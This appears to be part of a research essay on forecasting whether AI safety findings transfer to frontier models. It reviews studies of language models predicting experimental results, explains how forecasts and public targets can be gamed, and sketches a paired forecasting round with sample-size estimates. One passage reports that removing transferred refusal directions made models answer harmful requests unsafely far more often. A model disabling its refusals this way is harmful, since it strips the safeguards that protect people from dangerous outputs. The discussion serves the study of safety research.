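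AI researchers may find their own field harder to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked panels of five experts which of two published ideas had performed better on a set of tests. The panels' majority votes were right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance, though with so few pairs their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the results of earlier papers, got 64.4% of the same pairs right, while the leading models of the time performed at about chance without that training.

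Newer models are better at forecasting experimental results, even without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models forecast how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning systems. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated the size of large changes. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that models ranked new experiments more accurately when given records of past ones.

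Language models can also forecast the results of studies of people from the studies' registered plans. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used only results released after each model's training data ended, so the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect found in the other papers. But none of these studies tested forecasts of whether safety findings transfer, so accuracy on that question is unknown. An organiser should average many forecasts, include some from language models, and give no extra weight to forecasters' seniority or confidence.

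### What forecasts can miss

The person who chooses the predictions can determine the result. Another commenter on *EIS XIII*, Chris_Leong, thought it valuable to learn whether sparse autoencoders work on larger models, since independent researchers couldn't run that experiment. The paper got no credit for this under Casper's ten predictions. If he had added a prediction about it with a probability of 70% and judged that it came true, the paper's score would have risen from −0.74 to −0.44.

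Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Ten more correct predictions at 99% would have halved Casper's Brier score without showing any more insight. Similarly, Wu and Wei found that a probe was close to perfect on some public safety datasets after only 32 labelled examples, so predicting success on those datasets would carry almost no risk of being wrong.

Many forecasting questions never get an answer. Vivalt used language models to extract 14,103 questions from the registered plans for 39 economics papers, but could match only 5,307 to a reported result. After further checks, 1,459 remained, about 10% of the total. AI safety researchers rarely register such detailed plans, so an organiser who waited for ordinary papers to settle the questions would probably lose even more. The organiser could avoid most of this loss by commissioning the tests.

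Companies and researchers can also game a public target. A company that knows the test prompts can tune a method to them, and a researcher who has bet against a method can choose a strong baseline or delay publishing a success until after the deadline. Judges can keep the prompts secret until the test and fix the baseline beforehand, but they can't make a company run a test that might embarrass it.

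Finally, a finding can transfer without making anyone safer. Armstrong and colleagues also took the refusal directions they had carried over and removed them from the target models. An automated checker classed 33% to 54% of the responses to harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 6% to 8% normally. The same finding could help a developer understand refusals or help someone with access to a model's parameters disable them.

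### A paired forecasting round

A forecasting round could compare tooling-driven and problem-driven research by pairing findings from each. Raters would first classify the findings, then match them on age, the risk they address, the effort they took and the difficulty of the problem. The raters should not know how either finding performed on a frontier model, and should exclude any finding already tested on one.

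Forecasters would give each finding a probability of beating its baseline on the target model by the deadline. Judges who did not know the classifications or the forecasts would then test each finding against its baseline. Some problem-driven work needs a different criterion for success. For example, a sabotage test like SHADE-Arena might count as successful if it revealed a risk that the developer's existing tests had missed. The round would have to exclude theory with no testable method, so it could not represent all problem-driven research.

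Pairs in which both findings transfer, or neither does, don't help to show which kind does better. Wu and Wei faced the same situation when they compared their laws with a fixed rule for choosing probes. They counted only the 92 cases in which the two differed, and their laws did better in 60. For the forecasting round, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level is roughly

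n = 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

where b is the share of pairs in which only the problem-driven finding transfers and c is the share in which only the tooling-driven one does. Suppose that 50% of problem-driven findings and 30% of tooling-driven ones transfer, and that the outcomes within a pair are unrelated. Then b is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, c is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the round needs about 98 pairs. If the rates were 40% and 30%, it would need about 360.

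Close matching would reduce the number of pairs needed, because two findings about similarly difficult problems tend to succeed or fail together. With the original rates of 50% and 30%, but b at 0.25 and c at 0.05, about 59 pairs would be enough. Void tests would increase the number needed at the start. If judges could complete 70% of the tests, only about half of the pairs would have both results, so the organisers would have to start with 200 pairs to end up with 98.

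Forecasts could indicate, as the tests alone could not, whether people overrate convenient research when they decide what to work on, which is close to what critics claim. Suppose forecasters expected 45 of 98 tooling-driven findings to transfer and only 29 did, while their forecasts for problem-driven findings were about right. That would suggest the critics have a point. If forecasters were equally accurate about both kinds, the critics would need another explanation for why researchers choose the wrong problems.

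Running nearly 200 tests on frontier models would require far more cooperation than companies have offered. A pilot could instead use 20 pairs and the largest open-weight models. It would be too small to show which kind of research transfers better unless the difference were very large, but it would show how many tests the judges can complete and how often they agree.
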